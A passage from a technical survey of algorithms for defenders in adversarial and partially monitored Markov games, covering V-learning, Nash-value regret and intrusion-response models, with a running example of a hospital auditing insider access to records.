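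1 − e^(−β/n),

where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 5, the limit is 39% after 10 attempts, 4.9% after 100 and 0.5% after 1,000. The algorithm thus gradually loses interest in payoffs that never appear.

With high probability, the algorithm is within ε of the best worst-case strategy in all but about

S A H/(ε³ (1 − γ)^5 ρ)

steps. Here γ is a discount factor, which determines how much later payoffs count, and S and A count the combined states and actions of the task and the monitor. The last factor, ρ, is the lowest probability with which any payoff appears, leaving out those that never do. If a payoff appears in 5% of attempts instead of every time, the bound is 20 times as high. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler bandit problem that the dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable.

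They also tested the algorithm on 48 small tasks. It did better than the earlier algorithm from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 and about equally well on the other five. In a separate test, some cells of a grid had a payoff of −10 that the player could never see. The earlier algorithm starts with random estimates for such cells and never corrects them, so it kept returning to some of them. The new algorithm learned to avoid them, even when the monitor revealed the other payoffs only 5% of the time. When it was told in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps.

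This method would overestimate a hospital's losses if it used only exposed thefts. The algorithm averages the observed payoffs, which is accurate only if the chance of observing a payoff does not depend on the payoff itself. Outsiders expose thefts but never report that no theft took place, so every payoff the hospital observed would be a loss of 1. It would then estimate a loss of 1 per round even if thefts occurred in only 10% of rounds. The hospital could avoid this bias by inspecting every access in randomly chosen rounds, because it would also observe rounds without thefts.

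### When the payoff never appears

A payoff that stays hidden does not always matter. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) distinguishes three cases by considering all payoff functions that fit everything the player could ever observe.

- In a solvable problem, at least one strategy is best for all of these functions. For example, a hidden payoff makes no difference if every strategy collects it equally often.
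- In an unsolvable problem, there is no such strategy, so the player can never be sure that it has found the best one.
- In a hopeless problem, which is an extreme form of the unsolvable kind, every strategy is best for some payoff function. This happens if the player never sees any payoff.

In a hopeless problem, the player can still learn the transitions and the monitoring costs, but it has no basis for preferring one state over another. Assuming the worst doesn't help, because if every payoff has its lowest possible value, all strategies earn the same except for their monitoring costs.

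A hospital that never sees its losses but knows its payoff function is better off, because it can still limit its worst-case loss by sealing its records.

A player may also try to infer hidden payoffs from similar situations. Mohammedalamen and Bowling study a simulated robot that waters plants, some of which have no moisture sensor. They train a neural network on the cases where the robot sees its payoffs, then use it to predict the hidden ones. With these predictions, the robot performs almost as well as possible in some formally unsolvable problems. But the network can be wrong about situations unlike its training data. To make the robot more cautious, they train several networks, sample N of their predictions and choose actions that do well on average under the k worst.

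A hospital does something similar if it assumes that snooping is as common in wards without detailed logs as in wards with them. The assumption is riskier in a hospital than in a house full of plants, because an employee who knows which wards keep detailed logs can snoop in the others. None of the results on monitored processes cover an opponent who exploits the monitor's gaps.

### What each kind of information allows

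The table leaves out logarithms and, in the upper bounds, factors that depend on the size of the game. A "strategy with memory" can use everything the defender has seen in the current episode.

| What the defender sees | Restriction | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and payoffs | None | Best fixed strategy | At least min(√(2^H K), K) |
| States, payoffs and attacker's actions | Attacker repeats one policy with memory | Best fixed strategy | At least min(K, 2^H) |
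| States, payoffs and attacker's actions | Attacker draws from H policies without memory | Best fixed strategy | At least min(K, 2^H)/H |
| The same, and the attacker's policy after each episode | None | Best fixed strategy | At most √K |
| The same, and the attacker's policy after each episode | Attacker uses N policies | Best strategy with memory | At most N√K |
| The same, and the attacker's policy after each episode | Attacker uses 2^H policies | Best strategy with memory | At least min(K, 2^H) |
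| Own observations and actions | Attacker repeats one known policy | Value of the game | Exponential in the size of the game |
| Both players' observations and actions after each episode | Joint observations at each step distinguish the states | Value of the game | At most √K |
| States and payoffs | Attacker does not influence transitions | Best fixed strategy | At most √K |
| States and payoffs | Oblivious attacker alone controls transitions | Best fixed strategy | At most √T |
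| States and some payoffs | No attacker | Best worst-case strategy | Within ε in all but 1/(ε³ρ) steps |
| States but no payoffs | No attacker, unknown payoff function | Best fixed strategy | No guarantee |

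## Learning to secure the value of the game

A defender that can't match the best fixed strategy can still aim for the value of the game, which is the payoff it could guarantee against any attacker if it knew the game. It can learn to secure this value without seeing the attacker's actions.

### What the value promises

Suppose that on each of two days, a hospital audits one of its two wards and a thief steals from one of them. On the first day, the hospital earns 1 if it audits the thief's ward and 0 if it doesn't. If it misses the first theft, the theft gets into the news, and auditing the right ward on the second day earns only 0.6 instead of 1.

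The value comes from working backwards.

- On the second day after a quiet first day, a hospital that tosses a coin earns 0.5 on average, whatever the thief does. It cannot secure more, because the thief could toss a coin too.
- On the second day after a publicised theft, a coin toss secures 0.3.
- On the first day, the right ward is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the wrong one 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. A coin toss secures 0.9, which is the value of the game.

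In general, the value of state s at step h is

V\*\_h(s) = max over x of min over a of Σ x(d) · [P(s, d, a) + expected V\*\_(h+1)(next state)],

where x gives the defender's action probabilities, the sum runs over the defender's actions d, and the value after the last step is 0. The formula describes a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. It uses only the defender's payoffs, so a hospital can also apply it to staff who mean no harm. It then treats them as if they did.

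Nash-value regret over K episodes is

Σ over k of [V\*\_1(first state of episode k) − V(μ_k, ν_k)],

where V(μ_k, ν_k) is again the defender's expected payoff in episode k. If the average of this regret tends to zero, the defender's long-run payoff is, in the words of *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020), "no worse (in the long run) than its optimal worst-case reward".

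A defender who minimizes Nash-value regret is not guaranteed to profit from a weak attacker. If the thief always targets ward A, a hospital that keeps tossing coins has no Nash-value regret, even though it earns 0.9 and could earn 2 by auditing ward A every day. Unlike Nash-value regret, external regret "forces the algorithm to exploit the opponents" (Liu, Wang and Jin). The Nash-value benchmark also leaves out deterrence, so a chief who never chooses high inspection in the speeding game has no Nash-value regret.

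Tian and colleagues justify the weaker benchmark by showing that Nash-value regret never exceeds external regret. A strategy that secures the value of the game earns at least that value in every episode, and the best fixed strategy in hindsight earns at least as much in total. Nash-value regret can also be far smaller. In the combination lock, for example, a defender who never finds the code has no Nash-value regret, because the attacker could have withheld the reward.

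### V-learning

Tian and colleagues reach this benchmark with a version of V-learning, a method that Bai, Jin and Yu introduced in 2020 for training both players of a game together. For each state at each step, the defender keeps an estimate V(s) of the state's value and runs a separate bandit algorithm similar to Exp3. The estimates start at H, the highest possible total. On each visit to a state s, the defender does four things.

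1. Draw an action from the bandit algorithm's probabilities for s and play it.
2. Observe the payoff r and the next state s′.
3. Replace V(s) with (1 − α) · V(s) + α · (r + V(s′) + β). The weight α and the bonus β both shrink as the number of visits grows.
4. Charge the action a loss of H − r − V(s′), divided by (roughly) the probability of playing it, and update the probabilities.

In the game with two wards, suppose the estimate for the first day is 1.2, and the estimates for the second day are 0.7 after a quiet day and 0.5 after a publicised theft. The weight is 0.1 and the bonus 0.05. The hospital audits ward A, which had a probability of 0.5, and finds the thief there. The new estimate for the first day is

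0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.05) = 1.255.

The loss for ward A is (2 − 1 − 0.7)/0.5 = 0.6. If the thief had been in ward B, it would have been (2 − 0 − 0.5)/0.5 = 3.

The bonus keeps the estimates above the true values with high probability. Rarely visited states therefore get high estimates, and the bandit algorithms at earlier steps lead the defender to them until it has learned their values more accurately. The bonus also helps with the proof, because if the estimates are never too low, Nash-value regret is at most the sum of the first-step estimates minus what the defender earned. The defender can track that difference from its own records.

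Most learning methods for Markov games keep a table with an entry for every combination of state, defender action and attacker action. A defender who can't see the attacker's actions can't fill in this table. V-learning doesn't need entries for the attacker's actions, because the bandit algorithm it uses already allows for losses that an adversary chooses. It also doesn't need to know the transition function, because each visit to a state supplies a next state drawn from the true transition probabilities.

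V-learning does need the payoff and the next state, which are the only new information in steps 3 and 4. A hospital whose payoff r includes undetected thefts cannot observe r, but it can use an unbiased estimate if it knows what share of thefts outsiders expose. If it has to guess that share, V-learning will secure the value of the game implied by the guess.

### How fast V-learning works

The original version of V-learning gives recent visits too little weight for a defender who controls only one side. Tian and colleagues add a parameter G, which is at least 1, and set the weight after t visits to

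α = (GH + 1)/(GH + t).

Leaving out logarithms and a small term, they bound Nash-value regret by

√(G H^5 S A K) + K H/G,

where S is the largest number of states at any step and A the largest number of defender actions. The original version has G = 1. Its second term is then KH, which is the highest possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing. A larger G makes the estimates follow the attacker's behaviour more closely but bases them on fewer observations. With the best choice of G, the regret in long games is at most about

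H² (S A)^(1/3) K^(2/3).

This bound falls to a tenth of the highest possible payoff after about 1,000 · H³ · S · A episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 20 steps with two states and two actions, that is 32 million episodes. If G is set for a game of this length, the latest visit still has a weight of 2% after 10,000 visits, compared with 0.01% in a plain average. With 40 steps, the bound requires 256 million episodes, while the lock of that length has 1.1 trillion codes. Both numbers are far too large for a hospital with four-week rotations, but only the number of codes grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

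The number of attacker actions doesn't appear in the bound. This matters when there are many attackers, because the defender can treat them as one attacker whose action is the combination of theirs. Ten employees who each decide whether to snoop have 2^10 = 1,024 combined actions. The algorithm in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games*, which requires the defender to see these actions, has a bound that grows with their number to the power 3/2, here a factor of about 33,000. However, that bound grows only as √K.

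V-learning can also do better than its guarantee. The proof bounds the difference between the defender's estimates and its earnings, and a weak attacker raises both. Suppose the attacker plays the first step so badly in every episode that the strategy which secures the value would earn C more than the value at that step. Tian and colleagues show that the estimates then stay at least C above the value on average, so the defender must be earning nearly all of that extra payoff. But this argument guarantees no extra payoff against a thief who always targets ward A, because a coin toss earns 0.9 against every thief.

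### A benchmark between the value and the best fixed strategy

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, define a benchmark for the defender that is higher when the attacker is predictable. They compute the value as before, but restrict the attacker in each state to the K sets of action probabilities it used there during the K episodes, and call the result the empirical Nash value. Empirical Nash-value regret is the total of these values minus the defender's expected payoffs.

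The restriction can only help the defender, so the empirical value is at least the true value. The empirical value is also at most the average payoff of the best fixed strategy. A strategy that attains the empirical value earns at least that much in every episode, because it guards against everything the attacker did in any state, and the best fixed strategy does at least as well in total. Empirical Nash-value regret therefore lies between Nash-value regret and external regret.

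The table shows the three benchmarks per episode for the game with two wards.

| What the thief does | Value | Empirical value | Best fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always targets ward A | 0.90 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Always A in half of the episodes, A with probability 80% each day in the others | 0.90 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Always A in half of the episodes, always B in the others | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
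| Always A, except for one episode of always B in a million | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.00 |

In the third row, the best fixed strategy is to audit ward A on the first day and then use the state to infer the thief's target. The thief must be targeting A if the day was quiet and B if a theft was publicised. The empirical value does not reflect this inference, because it is defined for an attacker who can switch between past behaviours within an episode.

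The last row shows how fragile the new benchmark is. A single unusual episode lowers it to 0.9, because the empirical value depends on which behaviours occurred but not on how often. An attacker could therefore appear strong by playing well in only one episode.

### Epochs and restarts

To reach this benchmark, Liu and colleagues start from a simpler form of V-learning that Mao and colleagues published in 2022. The defender divides the visits to each state into epochs, each 1 + η times as long as the last. The state's value estimate stays fixed during an epoch. At the end, the defender replaces it with the average of r + V(s′) over that epoch, plus a bonus, and restarts the state's bandit algorithm from equal probabilities.

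Without factors for the size of the game, empirical Nash-value regret is at most about

ηC + √(K/η).

C measures how much the attacker varies. It is the sum, over all steps and episodes, of the distance between the attacker's action probabilities and the mixture of its past behaviours that would be hardest to play against. If the attacker never changes, C is 0, empirical Nash-value regret equals external regret, and η = 1/H gives regret of order √K. This settled whether V-learning can reach that rate in an unchanging environment, a question Tian and colleagues had left open. If C is a million in a game of a million episodes, the best η is 0.01, and both terms are 10,000, which is K^(2/3).

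The defender doesn't know C in advance, so Liu and colleagues add a procedure for restarting the algorithm. After each episode, the defender updates the total of its first-step estimates minus its actual payoffs, plus a margin for chance. Against an unchanging attacker, this total would stay below a known threshold. When it crosses the threshold, the defender restarts with fresh estimates, according to a schedule.

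- The first block allows four runs with η = 1/H. Each of these runs is a test for a change in the attacker's policy, because only a change should end it.
- If all four end, the defender starts a run with η = 1/(4H), which tolerates more variation.
- If that run ends too, the next block allows 16 runs with η = 1/H and then one with η = 1/(16H), and so on.

The regret is then at most about

min(√K + (C K)^(1/3), √(L K)),

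where L is the number of times the attacker changes its policy, plus one. The defender need not know C or L. The second expression covers attackers who change rarely but drastically. In the last row of the table, the hardest mixture for the hospital is half A and half B, so the thief is far from it every day, and C is a million. But the thief changes policy only twice, so L is 3. The first expression is about 11,000 and the second about 1,700.

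This bound can still grow to K^(2/3) if the attacker keeps changing strategy. The best known lower bound was only of order √K, so it was unclear whether hidden actions made the K^(2/3) rate unavoidable.

### Why value estimates lag behind the attacker

The same four researchers answered this question nine months later in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They first show what limits V-learning, using an example that is easier to follow when stated in terms of losses.

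A game has two steps and K = 1,000,000 episodes. In every episode, the defender's first action leads to the same state, where it has no choice to make. The loss there is 0 in the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in the last 10,000. Suppose the defender estimates this loss by a running average. After j episodes of losses, the estimate is

j/(990,000 + j),

which is only 1% at the very end. The bandit algorithm at the first step learns from this estimate. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the estimates add up to about 50, while the defender loses 10,000. If another first action led to a state without losses, the bandit algorithm would have little reason to try it.

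The defender could base its estimates on only the last W episodes. It would notice the change after about W episodes, but it would have to keep relearning which actions are slightly better. Liu and colleagues put the loss from relearning at about K/√W.

| W | Cost of noticing late | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

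The best compromise again gives regret that grows as K^(2/3). Liu and colleagues prove that epoch V-learning with a fixed η has Nash-value regret of at least K^(2/3)/192 in some two-step game against an attacker who changes policy at most once. This bound is only 52 for a million episodes, so it is more informative about the rate at which regret grows than about its size. Restarts would solve this problem, because a single change makes L equal to 2. The proof doesn't cover algorithms that adjust η, but these have no better guarantee against an attacker who changes policy often.

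### Tables of predictions

The new algorithm doesn't revise its value estimates at all. It starts with a long list of candidate tables, each with a fixed prediction of the remaining loss for every state after the first step. Each table has a weight and its own action probabilities in every state. After an episode, the defender calculates an error for each table at each step:

loss + prediction for the next state − prediction for the current state.

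A positive error means that the table predicted too little. It reduces the weight of the table and the probability of the action.

In the earlier example, one state's loss changes from 0 to 1. One table predicts a loss of 0 for that state, and another predicts a loss of 1. The prediction for the first state is always 0.

| Prediction | Error at the first step | Error at the second step, before the change | Error at the second step, after the change |
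|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In each row, the two errors add up to the real loss of the episode, which is 0 before the change and 1 after it. A table therefore can't gain weight just by making low or high predictions. But the second table assigns the loss to the first action, where the defender could have avoided it. If a safe action is available, the second table's action probabilities will have moved towards it long before the change. When the losses begin, the first table starts to lose 1 per episode and the second loses nothing. The weight then moves to the second table, with no delay from averaging over the 990,000 old episodes.

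The errors add up correctly only if the defender follows one table for the whole episode. Suppose the two tables have equal weight, and the first leads to the changing state while the second avoids it. The defender then reaches that state only by following the first table. If it gives both tables equal weight again once there, the second receives an error of −1 before the change, which deducts a loss that it had predicted but that was never counted against it at the first step. The average error in that state is then 0.5 below the real loss, so the defender's feedback is too favourable.

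Liu and colleagues correct this by letting the mixture of tables depend on the state. In the changing state, the defender should mostly follow tables with low predictions for it, because those tables lead there. Following only the first table removes the discrepancy, but if that table's overall weight is just 1%, the defender has to multiply the table's errors by 100 to use them in the update, which makes the feedback very noisy. Before each episode, the algorithm therefore looks for the mixture that minimises the discrepancy plus a penalty for noise, in the worst case over all the ways a hidden attacker could make one state follow another.

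Liu and colleagues prove that this worst case adds at most an amount proportional to the learning rate λ in each episode. Finding good tables and actions costs an amount proportional to 1/λ over the whole game. With λ of order 1/√K, both totals are of order √K, and empirical Nash-value regret is at most about

H^(3/2) S √(A K)

against any attacker, even one who sees the defender's policy before each episode. In this formula, S counts the states of all steps together. The rate in K matches the lower bound, so hiding the attacker's actions does not change how fast this kind of regret must grow. In the example with 20 steps and two states at each, the bound falls to a tenth of the highest payoff after about 6.4 million episodes, compared with 32 million for V-learning. With more than ten states per step, V-learning's bound gets there first.

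The algorithm needs a lot of computing time because its list of tables has to contain every combination of finely spaced predictions, so that one table is sure to be close to the true empirical values. With two states at the second step and a million episodes, each prediction has about a million possible values, so there are 10^12 tables. The running time per episode grows as the number of tables to the power 7/2, which is 10^42 here. A coarser grid would be enough for the √K rate, but the number of tables would still grow exponentially with the number of states. V-learning stores only one estimate per state and a few numbers for each action. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm can reach the √K rate.

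Running Exp3 with each fixed strategy as an arm also gives regret that grows as √K, but with an exponential factor. The new algorithm removes that factor from the regret but still takes exponential computing time.

### Unknown behaviour as a set of probabilities

A different line of work had already produced a √K bound. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a model assigns to each of the defender's actions a set of probability distributions over what the defender might observe, without describing the attacker's actions. For example, a hospital might have a model in which auditing ward A leads to a quiet day with a probability between 60% and 90%. The probability can vary within this range from one audit to the next for any reason, including what the hospital did before.

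A model's benchmark is the payoff of the action with the best worst case. If auditing ward B leads to a quiet day with a probability between 50% and 100%, and only quiet days count, ward A is better because its worst case is 0.6, which is therefore the benchmark. The defender starts with a list of possible models and does not know which are true. Several may be true at once, since a wide range of probabilities contains narrower ones. Low regret against every true model means that the defender does about as well as the highest benchmark among them. If the attacker never changes its behaviour, one true model has a single distribution for each state and action, and the benchmark rises to the payoff of the best fixed strategy.

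The learning method resembles a betting market. Each model has a bettor, who profits when the defender's forecasts fall outside the model's range and the model is true. Another bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate payoffs. The defender sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can win more than this total, so the defender can't keep making either kind of mistake. The defender then chooses actions that have low regret or help distinguish the remaining models. This method is also computationally inefficient, and the defender must be able to calculate its payoff from what it observes.

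For games with T episodes, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of about H√(S³ A T) when payoffs are scaled so that an episode's total is about 1. They present this as an improvement on the bound of Tian and colleagues, since the environment's choice of a distribution can stand for an attacker's action. But the environment makes this choice after seeing the state and the defender's action, so the game is turn-based, while in the games of Tian and colleagues both players move at the same time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) likewise pairs turn-based games with a model of uncertainty in which the worst case can depend on the state and the action, and simultaneous games with one in which it depends on the state alone.

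The order of moves can change the value of the game. In the game with two wards, the value falls from 0.9 to 0 if the thief sees which ward the auditors have chosen, because the thief can then steal from the other one even if they chose by tossing a coin. If the thief instead alternates between always A and always B without seeing the audits, the turn-based benchmark is still 0, because each audit might have met either behaviour, so a hospital that earned nothing would have no regret. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that Appel and Kosoy's bound does not carry over to simultaneous moves.

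The turn-based value is the right benchmark when an employee can see the auditors at work before opening a record. In that case, a hospital can't secure 0.9, and V-learning's guarantee does not apply. If the hospital instead picks which accesses to inspect after the day ends, the employee has to act without knowing the choice, so the higher benchmark applies.

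## When the defender knows the model but not the state

A defender who knows the rules of the game and all its probabilities can calculate a strategy instead of learning one by trial and error. But they may not know which state the game is in, in which case they can't work out their payoff even if they see every action. The exponential lower bounds for partially observable games don't apply here, because they concern a defender who doesn't know how states produce observations. Calculating the strategy can still take too long.

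### One player knows the state

Li and Shamma study repeated games in which chance picks the state once, before the first round, and only one player learns it. Both players know the payoff table for each state and see each other's actions. The player who doesn't know the state is the "uninformed" player. (In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, the same word describes a player who can't see the opponent's actions.)

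In their example, a network has a fast channel, which carries 3 units of data per round, and a slow one, which carries 1. Each channel is equally likely to be the fast one, and only the network knows which is. The uninformed player is an attacker, who can either block a channel or watch. The attacker sees which channel the network uses, but not how much data gets through. The attacker's loss is the amount of data that gets through, plus 1 if it blocks a channel.

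| Fast channel | Network uses | Attacker blocks 1 | Attacker blocks 2 | Attacker watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The method works equally well for an uninformed defender. For example, a hospital might see which of two wards' records an insider opens without knowing which ward's records the insider values.

If the network always used the fast channel, the attacker would know which channel was fast after one round, so in a three-round game the network's best strategy uses the fast channel only 64% of the time in the first round. With best play on both sides, the attacker loses 6.57 in total. An attacker who already knew which channel was fast could limit its loss to 5, and one who couldn't see which channel the network used would lose 7.5.

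### A vector with one entry per state

The attacker can't use Bayes' rule to update its belief about which channel is fast, because the update depends on the network's strategy, which the attacker doesn't know. Suppose each channel is equally likely to be fast, and the network uses channel 1 in the first round. The probability that channel 1 is fast rises to 64% if the network uses the fast channel 64% of the time, rises to 100% if it always uses the fast channel, and stays at 50% if it chooses by tossing a coin.

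The attacker can instead keep a vector with one entry per state. Each entry starts at minus the highest expected loss that the attacker's strategy allows in that state, which here is −6.57 for both states. After each round, the attacker sees which channel the network used and adds to each entry its own expected loss for that round in that state, given its action probabilities. The table shows these calculations for Li and Shamma's attacker strategy when the network uses channels 1, 1 and 2.

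| Round | Probability of blocking 1, blocking 2, watching | Network uses | Added if channel 1 is fast | Added if channel 2 is fast | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 | (−4.07, −5.07) |
| 2 | 0.54, 0.46, 0 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.46 | (−1.69, −3.61) |
| 3 | 0.68, 0.04, 0.28 | 2 | 1.68 | 3.60 | (−0.01, −0.01) |

After two rounds, the first entry is close to zero, so the attacker must avoid another large loss if channel 1 is fast. It therefore mostly blocks channel 1 in the last round. Every other sequence of channels also leaves both entries at zero or below, apart from rounding. So the attacker's expected loss is at most 6.57, whichever channel is fast and whatever the network does. When Li and Shamma simulated the game 5,000 times with both players using their best strategies, the average loss was 6.58.

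Sources call this vector "regret" because each entry is zero minus the loss that the strategy allows. In online learning, regret is a single number that compares a player's payoff with what another strategy would have earned. The attacker couldn't calculate that number here, because it never sees its losses. The vector requires only the payoff tables, the attacker's own probabilities and the network's actions, with no comparison to another strategy. The attacker uses it to choose what to do next.

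*Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Li, Langbort and Shamma) extends the method to states that change from round to round, as long as only the informed player's actions influence the changes. The uninformed player still needs to remember only the vector and the round number.

The drawback is that the attacker's strategy comes from a linear program whose number of variables grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Three rounds require 23 variables. In games without a last round, Li and Shamma give each round a weight that is 1 − λ times the weight of the one before, and plan only a limited number of rounds ahead. With λ = 0.7, a few rounds are enough. A hospital that cares almost as much about next month as about today might have λ = 0.01. To guarantee a loss within 10% of the highest possible value of the game, their bound requires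 planning about 750 rounds ahead, which means considering 2^750 sequences even if the insider has only two actions.

### Alerts as evidence

The attacker in the channel game sees all of its opponent's actions, but a hospital may see only alerts, which can have innocent causes. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) models a network intrusion as a stochastic game with three states: no intrusion, an intrusion under way, and game over. The attacker decides when to start and end the intrusion. The defender has seven actions, which it must take in a fixed order. The first revokes user certificates, and the last blocks all outside traffic, including traffic from legitimate clients.

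The defender gains by acting during an intrusion and loses by acting at any other time. It also loses in every step it lets an intrusion continue. It knows the size of each gain and loss, but not which applies, because it doesn't know the state. Every 30 seconds it sees a count of alerts, weighted by priority. The attacker sees the same alerts, the state and the defender's past actions.

The defender combines the alerts into a belief, the probability that an intrusion is under way. Suppose high alert counts occur in 5% of steps without an intrusion and 40% of steps with one. The current belief is 2%, and the defender expects the attacker to start with a probability of 1% in any step. Before the next count arrives, the belief rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.030. If the count is high, it becomes

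(0.030 × 0.40)/(0.030 × 0.40 + 0.970 × 0.05) = 0.20.

Two more high counts raise it to 67% and then 94%.

If an action gains 2 during an intrusion and loses 3 otherwise, its expected payoff is positive once the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way exceeds 60%. The defender would wait after the first high count and act after the second. This rule ignores the option of waiting for more evidence and the limit on the number of actions. Hammar and Stadler prove that the best response to any given attacker strategy can still take the form of belief thresholds, one for each number of remaining actions. The threshold stays the same or rises as the defender uses up actions.

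The theorem requires that a higher alert count is always at least as strong a sign of an intrusion as a lower one. Hammar and Stadler checked this condition on the alert distributions they estimated from measurements and found almost no exceptions.

The belief also depends on what the defender assumes about the attacker. If the defender assumes that the attacker starts with a probability of 10% per step instead of 1%, the first high count raises the belief to 52% instead of 20%. The vector avoids this difficulty in the channel game. Hammar and Stadler instead compute both players' strategies together by letting the players compete in a simulator.

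1. The defender looks for the thresholds that do best against a random mixture of the attacker's past strategies.
2. The attacker does the same against the defender's past strategies.
3. Both add their new thresholds to their mixtures and return to step 1.

### Testing the thresholds on an emulated network

To obtain realistic alert probabilities, Hammar and Stadler built a working copy of a company network with 31 components, real server software and automated clients. They recorded alerts over 23,000 steps, fitted probability distributions to them and used the distributions in the simulator. Each training run had 500 iterations and took about five hours on one graphics processor. After every iteration, they tested the strategies in 500 simulated games and five on the working copy.

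The learned defender was compared with three others. One acted on every alert, another acted whenever the intrusion prevention system Snort had dropped 100 packets, and the third knew exactly when the intrusion began, which no real defender would. As the attacker improved, the first two did worse and the learned defender did better. By the end, neither the learned defender nor its attacker could gain much by switching to another strategy.

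The attacker chose only when to start and stop. During an intrusion, it drew each command at random from a list of 25, such as port scans, password guessing and known exploits. A real intruder would choose commands that raise few alerts, which would change the probabilities on which the defender's belief is based.

### A network with 10^39 states

*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) uses a more detailed model. CAGE-2 is a public benchmark in which a defender protects a simulated network of 11 machines. The defender can inspect a machine, add decoy services, remove malware or restore the machine completely. The model records the attacker's access to each machine, the services running there and what the attacker knows about them, so it has about 10^39 states.

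No computer can store a probability for each of these states, so Le and Stadler use a particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of sample states.

1. Pick one of the previous samples at random.
2. Simulate one step from that state, using the action that the defender actually took.
3. Keep the resulting state if the simulated observation matches the real one, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until there are enough samples.

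The defender then picks one sample at random and passes it to a neural network, which chooses the next action. This shortcut discards much of the belief. If 40% of the samples show a compromised server, the network has a 40% chance of receiving one of them, and its input is then the same as if the server were certainly compromised.

Le and Stadler compare their method, BF-PPO, with CARDIFF, which leads the benchmark's public ranking. They use two attackers. One knows the layout of the network and goes straight for the target server, while the other explores and breaks into every machine it finds. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes, where 0 is perfect. The defender loses 1 point for restoring a machine, 0.1 or 1 point per step for each compromised machine, depending on where it is, and another 10 points for an interruption of the target server.

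| Attacker | Steps | CARDIFF | BF-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30 | −3.41 | −3.42 |
| Direct | 50 | −6.41 | −6.24 |
| Direct | 100 | −13.76 | −12.82 |
| Exploring | 30 | −5.64 | −4.22 |
| Exploring | 50 | −8.69 | −6.92 |
| Exploring | 100 | −16.60 | −11.56 |

Against the direct attacker, the differences could be due to chance, because even after 100 steps the difference is less than two standard errors. Against the exploring attacker, it is about nine standard errors. BF-PPO also needed fewer training episodes.

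But both attackers follow fixed strategies, and the simulator that BF-PPO uses to update its belief contains the attacker. Le and Stadler trained a separate defender for each attacker and tested it against the same one. The scores therefore measure how well a defender can infer the state when it knows how its attacker behaves, not how well it would cope with an unfamiliar attacker.

### From the simulator to a copy of the system

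*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) presents a software platform that extends the approach of Hammar's work with Stadler to other security tasks. The platform builds a working copy of a computer system, runs attacks on it, estimates a model from the measurements, trains a defender in simulation and tests the defender on the copy. If the defender does badly, the operator collects more data and repeats the process.

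Hammar tested the platform on four tasks: blocking or redirecting suspicious traffic, moving servers between network zones, recovering compromised servers, and deciding how many copies of a service to run. These gave six learning problems, three with a fixed attacker and three with one that adapts.

He compared the learned strategies with two fixed rules. One blocked traffic when the belief in a compromise exceeded 75%, and the other recovered a server whenever Snort raised an alert of at least medium priority. The learned strategies did considerably better than both. The 75% rule also used the model's belief, so a good belief was not enough without a good rule for acting on it.

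The learned strategies did slightly worse on the copies than in simulation. Hammar did not test the strategies on a system in real use, for safety and operational reasons. The attackers on the copies carry out actions from a predefined list, so a close match between simulation and copy is little evidence of how the strategies would do against attacks that are missing from both.

### What a model saves, and what happens if it is wrong

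A defender that knows the model can make its mistakes in a simulator, which is its main advantage over one that learns from scratch. Le and Stadler's defender trained for 40,000 episodes of 100 steps against each attacker, which would take about 11,000 years at one step per day. The simulator also reveals the state and the payoff during training, so a hospital could train on losses from undetected thefts, which it would never see in practice.

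First, though, it would need a model of those thefts. It could stage improper accesses to measure how often its software raises an alert, but that wouldn't show how many employees want to steal records or how much harm they would do. Hammar and Stadler don't need to know the attacker's motives, because they assume the attacker wants whatever is worst for the defender.

Small errors in the model have a limited effect on the defender's payoff in short games. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.1 percentage points in total at each step. A simulated episode and a real one then have at most a 0.1% chance of diverging at each step, or about 10% over 100 steps. Over those 100 steps, the defender's average payoff per step differs from the simulation by at most about 0.05. With errors of 1 percentage point, the limit is 0.37, which is a weak guarantee.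 Hammar also gives an upper bound on the loss from using a wrong model.

A wrong alert rate can do much more damage, because the error accumulates in the defender's belief. In the earlier example, high counts occurred in 5% of steps without an intrusion. Suppose a software update raises this to 20%, but the defender keeps using 5%. It multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 0.40/0.05 = 8 after each high count, and by 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 after each count that isn't high. In 100 steps without an intrusion, it sees about 20 high counts and 80 others, which together multiply the odds by about 125, and the odds keep growing on average as more such steps pass.

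The particle filter also fails if a real attacker does something that the simulator can't reproduce. No simulated observation will then match the real one, so the filter discards every sample and never finishes the step.

### When to reset a password

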